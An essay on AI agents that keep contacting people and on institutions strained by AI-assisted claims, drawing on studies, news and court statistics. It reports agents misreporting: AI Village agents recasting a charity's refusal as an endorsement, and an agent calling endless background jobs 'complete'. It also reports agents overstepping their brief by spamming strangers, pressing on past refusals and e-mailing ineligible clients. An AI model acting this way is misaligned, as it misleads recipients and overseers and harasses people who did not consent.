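Recipients may not always prefer a person. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, asked 3,514 people from eleven European countries to read the script of one phone call about an unpaid invoice, with either a human or an AI assistant. Readers of the human version rated the process slightly fairer, at 4.33 against 4.24 on a five-point scale, but both groups trusted the information equally. The clearest difference was in the estimated chance of feeling stigmatised, which was 19% with the human assistant and 11% with the AI.

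Clajus and Stricker work for PAIR Finance, a Berlin debt-collection firm with an interest in such findings. Participants didn't have to be in debt, and nobody phoned them. The human script also described a longer wait and more pauses, so readers were reacting to more than the word "AI". If the result on shame holds for real debtors, it may help explain the Chinese findings, because a promise is harder to break when someone is there to judge you. It would also mean that a follow-up plainly from a machine weighs less on the recipient's conscience, so ten messages from an agent might hurt less than ten from a person.

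### Who could afford to look serious

Effort was always an uneven test of interest, because the same letter takes far more effort from some people than from others. A recipient who judged interest by counting messages was therefore also measuring the sender's money, staff and fluency.

Suppose another applicant also values success at $50 but writes in a second language and needs 20 minutes for each message, or $6 of her time. Her first message would bring in only $5 on average, so she never writes. A company that values the contact at only $20 would still write to the same employer five times, because templates cut its cost to 25 cents a message. If an agent charges everyone one cent a message, she can write 13 times, as often as a fluent applicant who wants the job as much. Equal costs make the number of messages a fairer measure of interest, but only if the recipient keeps counting past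 the eleventh message, where the company would stop.

On Freelancer.com, workers whose letters had been the least tailored gained most from the writing tool. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers paid for engagement with the job but not, to any measurable degree, for general qualities such as good English. Showing that engagement in a foreign language still takes time, though, so the tool removed an obstacle.

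It is less clear that this got people work. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, but the result didn't hold in all their checks. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters but didn't get them more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who knew that applicants were using language models valued a good human-written letter more.

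Employers on Freelancer.com also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs on the website. The link between these scores and callbacks grew by 22% after the tool arrived. Meanwhile, a larger share of applications came from newcomers, who lack that track record. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, people who had never won a job on the site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards, though language models may not have caused that rise.

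The recipients' loss is harder to measure. Galdin and Silbert used estimates from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which proposals reveal nothing. The most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth won 14% more. Employers gained very slightly, because applicants who couldn't stand out by writing well competed on price, and lower wages made up for the worse matches. Workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market. Proposals on the real website still reveal something, and Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring, completed jobs or wages in the months after the tool's launch.

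An editor or a professor who receives hundreds of well-informed letters doesn't get that benefit. Losing the signal means they have to read more or make worse choices. The signal may not be lost everywhere, since easier writing can also help the right people stand out. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill describes conditions under which easier writing confuses recruiters and others under which it reveals skill more clearly. If agents mostly helped serious senders who had found writing too expensive, like the applicant with the $6 letters, a first message would become better evidence of interest than it is now.

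Recipients who can't tell serious senders from casual ones may also stop answering strangers, and people who write their own messages would then be the first to give up. If a first message's chance of success fell from 10% to 1%, it would bring in only 50 cents on average, so the serious sender, who spends $1.50 on each message, would no longer write at all. With an agent, the same sender would still write eight times, and the casual sender six.

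## Why an agent keeps trying when a person would stop

An agent that pays one cent per message would give up after 13 messages if it followed the stopping rule and weighed the cost of each message against the likely return. An agent built on a language model usually doesn't make this calculation. It works from an instruction, a record of what has happened so far and some tools, and at each step it picks an action that seems to advance the task. Most people don't make the calculation either, but other things make them stop.

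### Tiredness, embarrassment and other work

People get bored of asking for the same thing repeatedly and want to go home after an afternoon on the phone, so each attempt feels harder than the one before. An agent can send its hundredth message about as easily as its first. That may be partly why the Chinese lender's software kept trying longer than its human callers, although the callers may simply have had larger debts to pursue.

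Some models do something like giving up. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes the AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage sets goals for AI agents and gives each one a computer and an e-mail account. One agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to abandon tasks. It once quit a game it was playing well because the screen wouldn't scroll, when there was nothing to scroll to. Giving up for reasons like this is little help to the people an agent contacts, because it doesn't depend on whether they want to hear more.

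Embarrassment works differently. A person about to send a fourth note imagines the recipient sighing at the name in the inbox, and may have to face that recipient later. An agent can write a good description of this reaction if somebody asks for one, but nothing makes it do so before each message. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page on the experiment's own website, includes a line that one village agent wrote about unrequested messages: "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile". By then the agents had sent hundreds of them, and recipients had complained. (A language model wrote the page's summary of events, which carries a warning that it may contain errors.)

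Mona, an agent that manages a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, often sends suppliers several e-mails with the subject "EMERGENCY" after making a mistake with an order, according to a company post that Willison (2026) quotes. Mona has ordered 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. Most human managers would be embarrassed to send the second e-mail.

People also stop because they have other things to do, while an agent often has only its task. In October 2025 the organisers of the AI Village encouraged the agents to "focus on this goal exclusively" until the next goal began. Speed had little to do with how much the agents sent. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the experiment's logs to reconstruct what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did on Christmas Day. It sent thank-you notes to three programmers at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43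 by clicking through Gmail's ordinary web page. A practised typist could have sent them faster, but would have had to give up part of Christmas to do it.

### When silence counts as unfinished work

Suppose a manager tells an agent to get a delivery date from a supplier. The agent writes to the supplier and later checks the inbox. If the supplier has refused to discuss the date, the agent can report that. If there is no reply, the task is still open, so the obvious next step is to write again. The same reasoning applies after every unanswered message.

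A human employee given the same instruction would assume a condition that the manager left out, such as "unless they clearly don't want to talk to us". The manager can give the agent an explicit limit, such as "write twice, a week apart, and then tell me if they haven't replied". The agent can then complete the task even if nobody replies.

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested how much it matters whether somebody writes such conditions down. In his simulation, an agent e-mailed quarterly updates to the clients of an invented Hong Kong asset manager. The firm had 415 contacts, of whom only 14 were eligible, and over the day a simulated manager sent six messages complaining that the agent was reaching too few people. None of them told the agent to drop a condition. When its instructions listed the conditions for eligibility, the agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of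 15 runs. When they said only that it helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, it did so in 13 of 15, and in one run it contacted 220 people. (The abstract gives 2 runs instead of 4, but that figure comes from a test with only three complaints.)

Voroshilov was studying missing consent, so his recipients neither ignored the agent nor refused it. But the manager's complaints had much the same effect as an empty inbox, because the agent could see from them that its work wasn't done. Even with written conditions, the agent searched for a wider group of contacts in every run, but it usually decided not to write to them.

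Training may add to the problem. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested six agents on questions that the documents available to them couldn't answer. When the search tool refused, three of the agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4% with an ordinary tool. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded the answer "unknown", declined less than 1% of the time and got 94% wrong. The tool's refusal also made little difference to two recent Anthropic models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which declined 3.2% of the time instead of 1.4%. An instruction in the prompt had a larger effect, raising their rate to 17.3%.

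These agents made up answers instead of asking again, and they weren't contacting people. Still, the Search-R1 result suggests why an agent might persist. If training never rewards an agent for returning without an answer, the agent may learn to treat that as failure, even when it is the correct outcome.

### Repeats that nobody decided on

An agent can also send repeated messages without deciding to persist. The agents tested in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging accounts, files and a scheduler. By default, OpenClaw runs the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If the checklist says to write to a supplier again when they haven't replied, the supplier could get 48 messages in a day, even though each run followed its instructions correctly and sent only one.

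In one test, a researcher asked an agent to keep updating a file and checking it. The agent started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. In an earlier test, the same agent had watched its files for changes, waited longer between checks and stopped after about three minutes. Agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless their owners told them to, and usually asked for more instructions instead.

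Agents also keep trying because they lose context. People generally remember that they wrote to someone yesterday. A language model keeps no memory from one run to the next, so the surrounding software has to supply a record, usually notes that the agent saved earlier. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. Nobody had specified when a message counted as dealt with. The researchers asked the agent to devise a way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages.

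Good notes can keep an agent from sending the same e-mail twice. Claude Opus 4.5 needed four sessions to send the third Christmas e-mail, to the programmer Rob Pike. The first session ended after it had typed the address, the second after the subject line and the third after the text. Each time, the agent noted that it hadn't yet sent the e-mail, and its second and third notes added that the folder of sent messages held 58 items. When the count reached 59, it knew that the e-mail had gone. If it had then wrongly noted that the e-mail was unsent, it could have sent Pike a second copy.

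The third source is parallel copies of an agent. In a small office, people overhear one another's calls and can say that somebody has already tried the supplier. Larger organisations lose track even without AI, as the Mail on Sunday did with requests to desist. Two of the village agents approached the charity Heifer International and were refused separately by different staff members, even though the agents shared a group chat. A company could run 100 copies of an agent, each limited to three messages, and still send one person 300. Automatic software retries can multiply that number.

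### What agents do after a refusal

Direct measurements of how often agents write to someone who doesn't answer are hard to find. The closest research is on sales and persuasion, where the other person is replying.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent that sold subscriptions for a Chinese matchmaking service to parents looking for partners for their adult children. In six of ten conversations, the parent turned down the sales pitch at least three times and the agent carried on. The researchers had picked these ten for high engagement, which excluded parents who said no once and left, so the figure isn't a rate for all the agent's conversations.

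The agent wrote individual messages about as well as human sales consultants did. Chen and colleagues gave it human sales conversations cut off at 50 different points and compared its next message with the consultant's. Each did better 19 times, and they tied 12 times. The agent did worse over whole conversations, where it had to judge when to press and when to stop. This is roughly what one would expect if it picks a plausible next message each time without considering how many came before, but the study can't confirm that.

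The company then changed the agent's instructions. The new version sorted refusals into soft, hard and final ones, limited the number of messages at each stage of a sale, and held back the sales pitch until the parent showed some trust. In the first round of safety tests, both versions of the agent had failed, mainly because they missed refusals. In the second round, one version passed every test. The other scored higher for pacing but missed a soft refusal, so the company didn't approve it. No published result shows whether the agent then put less pressure on real parents.

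An agent doesn't always keep going longer than a person would. In a field trial of sales chats, *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a median of eight messages per conversation for a specially trained agent, six for a general-purpose one and nine for human sales staff. A conversation cost 6 cents with the trained agent and $3.40 with a human. The operators set a ceiling on forbidden pressure tactics, and both agents stayed well below it. But these customers were taking part in the conversation, so the trial doesn't show what either agent would have done the next day if they had stopped replying.

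Whether an agent stops can also depend on the reason given for a refusal. In the scripted dialogues of *Never say never* (2026), an agent tried to persuade patients to attend physiotherapy. It always stopped when the patient mentioned flu-like symptoms. When the patient said only that they still weren't up for it, the agent usually asked why, so that it could adapt the session. A friend might do the same, but a patient who gives no reason may not want to discuss one.

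The closest example to an ordinary follow-up is a sample dialogue in *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents. A customer says they will think about buying some fitness equipment. The agent offers a discount, then says that other hesitant customers ended up happy, and then promises "no pressure" before warning that stock is limited. The customer asks it to stop. The customer is a language model trained on conversations between real people, and the agent loses marks for the exchange. Training with such a simulator could teach an agent to stop earlier, at least with customers who say that they object. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project during a test.

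### The OpenClaw messages

In late January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with the AI agent OpenClaw, which at first sent him a news digest each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, he says, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts as well (Bloomberg Law, *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026).

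Boyd's agent seems to have been stuck in a runaway loop, since it is hard to see what purpose the later messages could have served. But the full Bloomberg report, which also appeared in The Star as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, gives no cause. Shapira and colleagues saw failures in the same software that suggest two possible causes. Boyd's agent may have kept answering messages it had already answered, or it may have mistaken its own messages for new ones. One of the agents they studied made the second mistake on the chat service Discord, where it concluded that a second copy of itself was talking. Boyd called the software "dangerous" and changed its code. Peter Steinberger, who created the software, told Bloomberg that it wasn't finished and was meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks.

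A limit of three messages a day to each person would have helped here, because Boyd and his wife would have received at most six a day between them. The program that sends the messages would have to enforce the limit, because an agent that has lost track of what it sent can't tell when it has reached three. The limit would have helped the other contacts less, because it doesn't restrict how many people an agent can write to, and even one message from a stranger's malfunctioning assistant is a nuisance.

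### The AI Village e-mails

In October 2025 the village's organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web tool for checking which benefits a person could claim. After Reddit blocked their attempts to advertise it, they turned to e-mail. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), also summarised by a language model, they contacted more than 50 organisations on 28 October. By the next day they had received a refusal from Heifer and a few automatic replies promising an answer within five business days. They sent "urgent follow-ups" with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines anyway. They were in a hurry because the goal ended on 31 October, a deadline the charities didn't share.

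The agents also presented refusals as endorsements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and told the other agents this was "social proof". Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received, but its notes later contained both that refusal and Sonnet's claim. It was soon telling other organisations that Heifer had validated the tool and was using it worldwide. A human team might exaggerate too, but someone who had read the refusal would probably have objected.

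A second campaign, for a word puzzle, followed in November. Tekofsky counts about 300 attempted e-mails from the Claude agents over two weeks, to charities and games journalists. Most went to addresses the agents had invented, and only a few dozen reached anybody. But AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* reports that 60 arrived at healthcare organisations alone, so the number delivered is uncertain. Most of the e-mails seem to have been first approaches, and the clearest exception is the follow-ups of 29 October.

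In December the agents' goal was to perform as many acts of kindness as possible, and an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Although this rule could have encouraged the agents to press recipients for thanks, they seem to have e-mailed new people instead when they got no reply. They counted an act as verified once the e-mail appeared in the sent folder, then went on to the next name. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and received one clearly grateful reply, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business.

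Pike published a furious response to the e-mail he received. The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." It is unclear whether the agents wrote to anyone else after the first complaint reached them. AI Digest says they found both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but according to the logs, the e-mail to van Rossum went out at 18:28.

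On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited e-mail. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, admitted to Willison that the organisers probably should have done this when the agents began writing to charities. He also defended the experiment. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking quotes him as saying that it was valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

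A cap on follow-ups would have changed very little that Christmas. Pike was angry about a single e-mail, which even a limit of one message per person would have allowed. A daily limit on the number of strangers contacted would have spared some recipients. The organisers then restricted the agents to writing to people who had contacted them first, which in effect set that limit at zero.

A cap could have done more in October. With a required one-week wait before following up, the goal would have ended before the agents could send any "TODAY ONLY" messages. A shared count for each organisation could have prevented the second approach to Heifer.

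According to AI Digest, the agents immediately accepted the December rule and stopped their e-mail campaigns. They then began preparing unrequested contributions to open-source projects, which maintainers would have had to review. Binksmith added a second rule, against such contributions, 37 minutes after the first.

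## Institutions that relied on people giving up

An employer doesn't have to answer a stranger who writes about a job, but a benefits office, a court or a health insurer usually has to decide the claims that reach it. These institutions have also depended on the effort a claim takes, because many people who could make one never start, and many who start don't finish. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, note that many public services run close to capacity, and that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If everyone entitled to those benefits applied, the money could run short even if nobody broke a rule.

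### Hassle as a way of rationing

Scholars of public administration call the effort of dealing with government *administrative burden*. Schmitz and colleagues divide it into three kinds, following Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2015). *Learning costs* are the work of finding out that a benefit exists and who qualifies. *Compliance costs* come from filling in forms, collecting documents and meeting deadlines. *Psychological costs* include the strain of explaining a case to yet another official and the humiliation that repeated contact with a bureaucracy can bring. Some governments leave these burdens in place knowing that they reduce claims, or even maintain them on purpose.

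Economists have defended such hurdles as a way to direct help to the people who need it most. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call them "ordeals", meaning burdens that a claimant must bear to get help and that benefit nobody else. They imagine a payment worth 100 units of well-being to one person and 10 to another. If applying takes 11 units from each of them, the first still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't. The office doesn't have to find out who needs the money more, which it often can't observe.

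An agent that did nine-tenths of the paperwork would cut the burden of applying to 1.1 units. Both people would then apply, and the office could no longer use the paperwork to tell them apart. The person in greater need would be almost ten units better off than before, as long as the money lasted.

Nichols and Zeckhauser say the defence holds only if a hurdle burdens impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. They think Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, might meet this condition by paying only for treatment in hospital, because very sick people often want to be there anyway. But that rule also affected a little girl with viral encephalitis, who preferred to be at home, until President Reagan intervened. Paperwork seems less likely to meet the condition. If illness raises the burden of a form to 120 units, a sick person won't claim a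 benefit worth 100, although a healthy applicant will fill in the same form for a benefit worth 12.

A field experiment in Indonesia by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues suggests that a little hassle can sort applicants, but more hassle only deters them. Requiring people to apply for aid helped direct it to the right households. Placing the testing centre further away reduced the number of applications without improving the targeting, as a commenter on the blog Roving Bandit (2012) pointed out.

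### What an agent takes over

Schmitz and colleagues list which of these burdens agents could reduce. An agent can explain the rules in plain language and watch for benefits its user has never heard of. It can draft a legal argument, attach the supporting documents and answer a letter before the deadline. It can then keep checking on the case, make follow-up calls, respond to rejections and alert the user only when they need to make a decision.

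Following up is the step that most depends on persistence. Someone who receives a rejection after three months has to find the energy to start again, often while ill or short of money. An AI agent can process the rejection like any other document. Claims management firms already take on this effort for a share of the payout. They have long used templates to file compensation claims in bulk, for delayed flights among other things.

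In the stopping rule, hassle is part of c, the cost of an attempt. But when the sender is claiming something the recipient owes, the chance of success doesn't necessarily fall with each attempt. An office's silence is weak evidence about whether a claim is valid, so a claimant with a good case may have nearly the same chance on the fifth attempt as on the first. People who stop chasing such a claim have often just run out of time or patience.

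### Eighty-four surges

Schmitz and colleagues use the term *agentic flooding* for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search.

They looked at 13 areas of government, from tax and benefits to public consultations, in each of 12 countries. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that might have seen a surge. A case entered the dataset only if AI could plausibly make the service easier to use and official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand. The government body or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, also had to attribute that change to AI. Language models gathered and reviewed the evidence, and the first author checked each recommendation. Fewer than one candidate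 in twenty passed, leaving 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

In 87% of the cases, people were using AI to produce sophisticated legal text cheaply. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. The number of requests rose in 60% of cases, their complexity rose in 90%, and both rose in half. In 34 cases, requests became longer or more complicated without a recorded rise in their number, so a cap on attempts would not help in those cases.

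Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, mostly with small or non-binding measures such as guidance on using AI. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, for instance to sort public comments or detect fake medical certificates. In 14 they made access harder, as when Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy. In another 13 they made minor redesigns.

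People had a chatbot write the text but still did most of the work by hand, finding the right office and submitting the text themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, so their cases are evidence of easier writing more than of tireless follow-up. They may have missed some agents, because a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

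They also don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the cases include yearly volume figures, and some of the rises they plot began before ChatGPT's release. They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But the mistakes needn't be independent, because officials read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog has a reason to prefer a cause outside its control. The search also included only cases in which somebody had blamed AI, so it was bound to find agreement.

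The strain was moderate compared with that of earlier mass comment campaigns. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to relax legal duties to respond. The more serious cases included objections to Dutch property valuations, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and lawsuits in Germany's social courts. In these cases, a successful claim is worth money or each submission obliges the authority to act, and the difficulty of submitting one had been the main limit on demand.

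### The German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes over welfare, health insurance and unemployment benefit. With few exceptions, claimants pay no court fee, need no lawyer and don't owe the authority's costs if they lose. The judge has to establish the facts however poor the filing is.

Christine Fuchsloch, president of Germany's Federal Social Court, told the newspaper taz in *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen* that she could well understand why people now upload an official decision to a chatbot and ask whether they can sue. Social law pays lawyers badly, and one recent claimant had asked 25 lawyers to take his case without success.

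Bindra's *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* reports on a survey by a German judges' journal, which found that ordinary suits rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%. The rise was steeper in the first half of 2026, when the courts of Lower Saxony received 3,083 urgent applications, up from 1,495 a year earlier, and 14,120 ordinary suits, up from 11,685. The vice-president of the state's higher social court attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026).

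The length of the filings adds to the work. Hamburg's justice senator, Anna Gallina, said that people now send 80 pages where one or two would have been enough, and Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of more than 4,000 pages. Many filings cite rulings that don't exist, but judges have to read them closely because they also contain some valid points. Urgent applications take priority, so the extra work makes other claimants with ordinary suits wait longer.

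Most of these figures count new cases, but Fuchsloch also described behaviour closer to persistence. She said claimants who lose tend to blame the court, not the chatbot, and immediately ask the chatbot what they can do about the ruling. By 31 August 2026, the higher court for Lower Saxony and Bremen had received 15% more appeals in urgent cases than in all of the previous year, a pace that would put the full year about 70% up. But urgent applications in Lower Saxony's lower courts had roughly doubled, so the figures don't suggest that losing claimants have become more likely to appeal.

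It is hard to tell how many of the AI-written claims deserve to win. Hesse's justice minister, Christian Heinz, called the success rate of such urgent applications "extremely low". Fuchsloch said that some people, though clearly not most, do get extra benefits or avert a cut. Neither gave a figure. Ordinary claims often fail as well. At the Sozialgericht Detmold, 12.1% of the claimants' suits that ended in 2025 succeeded in full, according to its *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*. Medienservice Sachsen reports that, among suits in Saxony that ended without a ruling, claimants withdrew 5,643, but the authorities conceded 1,403 and settled 576, so the claimant got something by going to court in just under a quarter.

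AI's share of the increase remains uncertain. The federal government wrote in May that it had no robust figures showing a recent rise in AI-written filings (Deutscher Bundestag, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026). Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) lists changes in benefit law and the state of the economy as causes alongside AI. The courts had some room to absorb the extra work. New cases had fallen by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a large association that represents people in disputes over benefits.

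Some courts kept up quite well in 2025. Detmold received 11% more cases but ended the year with a slightly smaller backlog. The president of the Duisburg court blamed AI for much of its jump in urgent cases, yet Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports that the court's backlog grew 4.4% and the average length of a case fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. Those figures predate the steeper rise of 2026.

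Urgent applications are currently free, but the presidents of the higher social courts have asked for a fee of 15 euros on each, to make people consider whether they really need to file one. Saxony and Hesse took up the idea at a meeting of state justice ministers in Hamburg on 19 November 2026. According to taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden*, the ministers couldn't agree, because a fee might also stop justified applications. A working group is to make proposals by February, and the federal parliament would then have to pass a law.

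### Freedom of information in Australia

The Australian government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it proposed application fees for some freedom-of-information requests in a 2025 bill. The bill would also have banned anonymous requests and let agencies refuse any request likely to need more than 40 hours of work. The lower house passed it in November 2025, but the government lacked the votes in the Senate. The bill left the Senate's agenda on 5 March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). In one passage, Schmitz and colleagues list the reintroduction of these fees among responses that appear effective, but the fees never took effect.

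The figures available at the time did little to support the government's explanation. The Australia Institute, a think tank, found that agencies decided 21,000 requests in 2023–24, down from a peak of 34,000 in 2016–17. IDM's *FOI System Costs Soar $A61 Million* reports that the average request took 51 hours, up from 13 in 2006–07. These figures stop too early to rule out a wave of AI requests in 2025, but the system had clearly become slow and expensive before then. At an estimated A$50 per request, the fees would have recovered 0.6% of the system's cost, so almost any relief would have had to come from deterring people from making requests.

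The 40-hour limit would have perversely let a slow agency refuse a request that an efficient one would have had to answer. Agencies caused some of the delay themselves. The national auditor examined three departments and found poor records of their searches for documents. IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test* reports that the auditor also criticised a draft Treasury policy that told staff to send out decisions on Fridays, which delayed releases.

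### Denied insurance claims

Americans rarely appeal when a health insurer refuses a claim. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual plans, denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their own networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about three in a thousand. These figures come from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Roughly a third of the appeals succeeded. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its totals work out at 63%.

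The figure of three in a thousand probably exaggerates how readily patients give up, because some of the denied claims were duplicates and a provider may file a new claim that the insurer then pays. Appeals were more common but still infrequent in a 2023 KFF survey, in which one in ten insured adults who had experienced a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal.

Time alone doesn't seem to explain why patients don't appeal. If an appeal takes two hours, a patient who values an hour at $18 spends $36 worth of time on it, so with a one-in-three chance of success, an appeal would be worth making for any claim above $108. Having to find out what their rights are is a likelier obstacle, since only 40% of consumers in the survey believed they had a right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure.

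Insurers also require advance approval for some treatments. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers in three markets and gives these averages for standard requests in 2025.

| Market | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mainly for people over 65) | 12% | 67% |
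| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Patients rarely appeal these denials either. A high rate of reversals doesn't prove that the insurer was careless, because the first request may have lacked a document. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so we can't conclude that half of all denials are mistakes. But even if only a tenth were, many patients would be going without coverage their insurer owed them.

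KFF says AI tools might help patients and doctors appeal, but reports no results from them. The German courts give the best available indication of what such tools might do. People there contest many more decisions than before. Most of the challenges fail, but some people get money they would otherwise have gone without.

### Why a cap could reward stalling

These figures support the strongest objection to limiting persistence. When an institution owes someone an answer, its silence doesn't count as a polite refusal. A claimant who writes again is asking the institution to do its job, and the institution can end the follow-ups at any time by making a decision. It is then largely to blame for the 50 cents' worth of attention that each message takes from the recipient in the earlier example.

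Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $500 each. If three patients appeal and win, the insurer pays $1,500 and keeps $498,500. If AI agents appealed all 1,000 refusals, the insurer would have to pay every claim plus the cost of handling the appeals, which is more than it would have spent by paying at once. Widespread appeals can therefore protect even patients who never appeal, by making careless refusals unprofitable.

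If a rule limited each patient to three attempts but set no deadline for the insurer to reply, the insurer would know that it could ignore three letters and keep the money. The limit would also be one-sided, since insurers already use automated systems to process claims.

Medicare Advantage may offer some evidence that persistence makes institutions more careful. If a plan rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, so the patient gets a second challenge without doing anything. The other two markets do not have this step. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the prospect of review encourages plans to examine appeals more closely the first time, which might help explain why they reverse 67% of the denials that patients appeal. The markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

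The objection applies best to the Australian departments that delayed releases and to any insurer that profits when patients give up. It mostly doesn't apply to German social judges, because they do answer. When they fall behind, the people who wait longest are other claimants.

### When everyone persists

The reply to the objection is that institutions can put the old hurdles back rather than put up with endless persistence. Schmitz and colleagues list fees, identity checks, compulsory in-person appointments and the closure of online channels. They expect governments under pressure to choose such measures because they are the quickest to introduce. Hiring staff needs money, and redesigning a service can take years.

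New hurdles would hurt people without agents most. If an institution added a fee, everyone would pay it, but people without agents would also have to write their own letters, which an agent can do in minutes. Poorer people and those less used to computers, who already find official procedures harder, would be worse off than before anybody had an agent.

The German fee fails Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition, because it would burden the people in greatest need more than anyone else. *Neue Gebühr für die Klage beim Sozialgericht?*, an article on a website for welfare claimants, points out that 15 euros may have to buy several days' food at the end of the month. Jens Blüggel, who presides over a higher social court, has suggested waiving the fee for people who apply at the court in person. That requirement fails the condition for the same reason, since somebody who was too ill to leave home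 or would have to borrow the fare couldn't meet it. The fee would also deter some hopeless applications, but nobody has shown that most of the applications it deterred would be hopeless.

Some measures could reduce the courts' work without charging for access. VdK's head of legal affairs, Holger Lange, proposes limiting filings to a few pages, as Europe's highest courts already do. Courts in Lower Saxony provide simple forms and have offices where staff write down people's claims. NRV (2026), an association of German judges, suggests an assisted digital application for the social courts. These measures deal with long filings and irrelevant material, which made up much of the burden in Schmitz and colleagues' cases, and they also help people without an agent. They would do less about the number of claims, so courts would still need more judges or better tools to handle them.

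So far, there is better evidence of harm from people giving up than from institutions' backlash. Insurers overturn a third or more of the denials that are appealed, and almost nobody appeals. Governments had added hurdles in only 14 of the 84 cases, the Australian fees failed in parliament, and the German fee is undecided. That could change quickly if agents start following up on submissions as well as writing them. But it would be odd to limit claimants now to spare them limits that institutions might impose later.

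The case for persistence is strongest while a decision is overdue. Once the institution has given a reasoned answer, the claimant can use whatever appeal the law provides, and there is much less reason to send the same argument to the same office a fifth time. A general cap on contact would therefore need an exception for people who are still owed a reply. Even then, daily reminders can do harm if the office is short of staff rather than stalling, because each one takes time from somebody else's claim, and that person may have no agent to send reminders.

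## Limits that already exist on repeated calls and automatic retries

A debt collector, like a claimant waiting for a benefit, is usually chasing something the recipient owes, but US law still restricts how often the collector may call. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors from calling someone "repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". That wording is about as vague as the British newspapers' ban on persistent pursuit. In November 2021, a rule called Regulation F added numerical limits.

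### Seven calls in seven days

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote Regulation F mainly for firms that collect debts owed to somebody else. *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* presumes that a collector has broken the law if it calls a person about a particular debt more than seven times within seven consecutive days, or calls again within seven days of a telephone conversation about that debt. The day of the conversation counts as the first day, so a collector who speaks to someone on Thursday 13 August can call again on Thursday 20 August.

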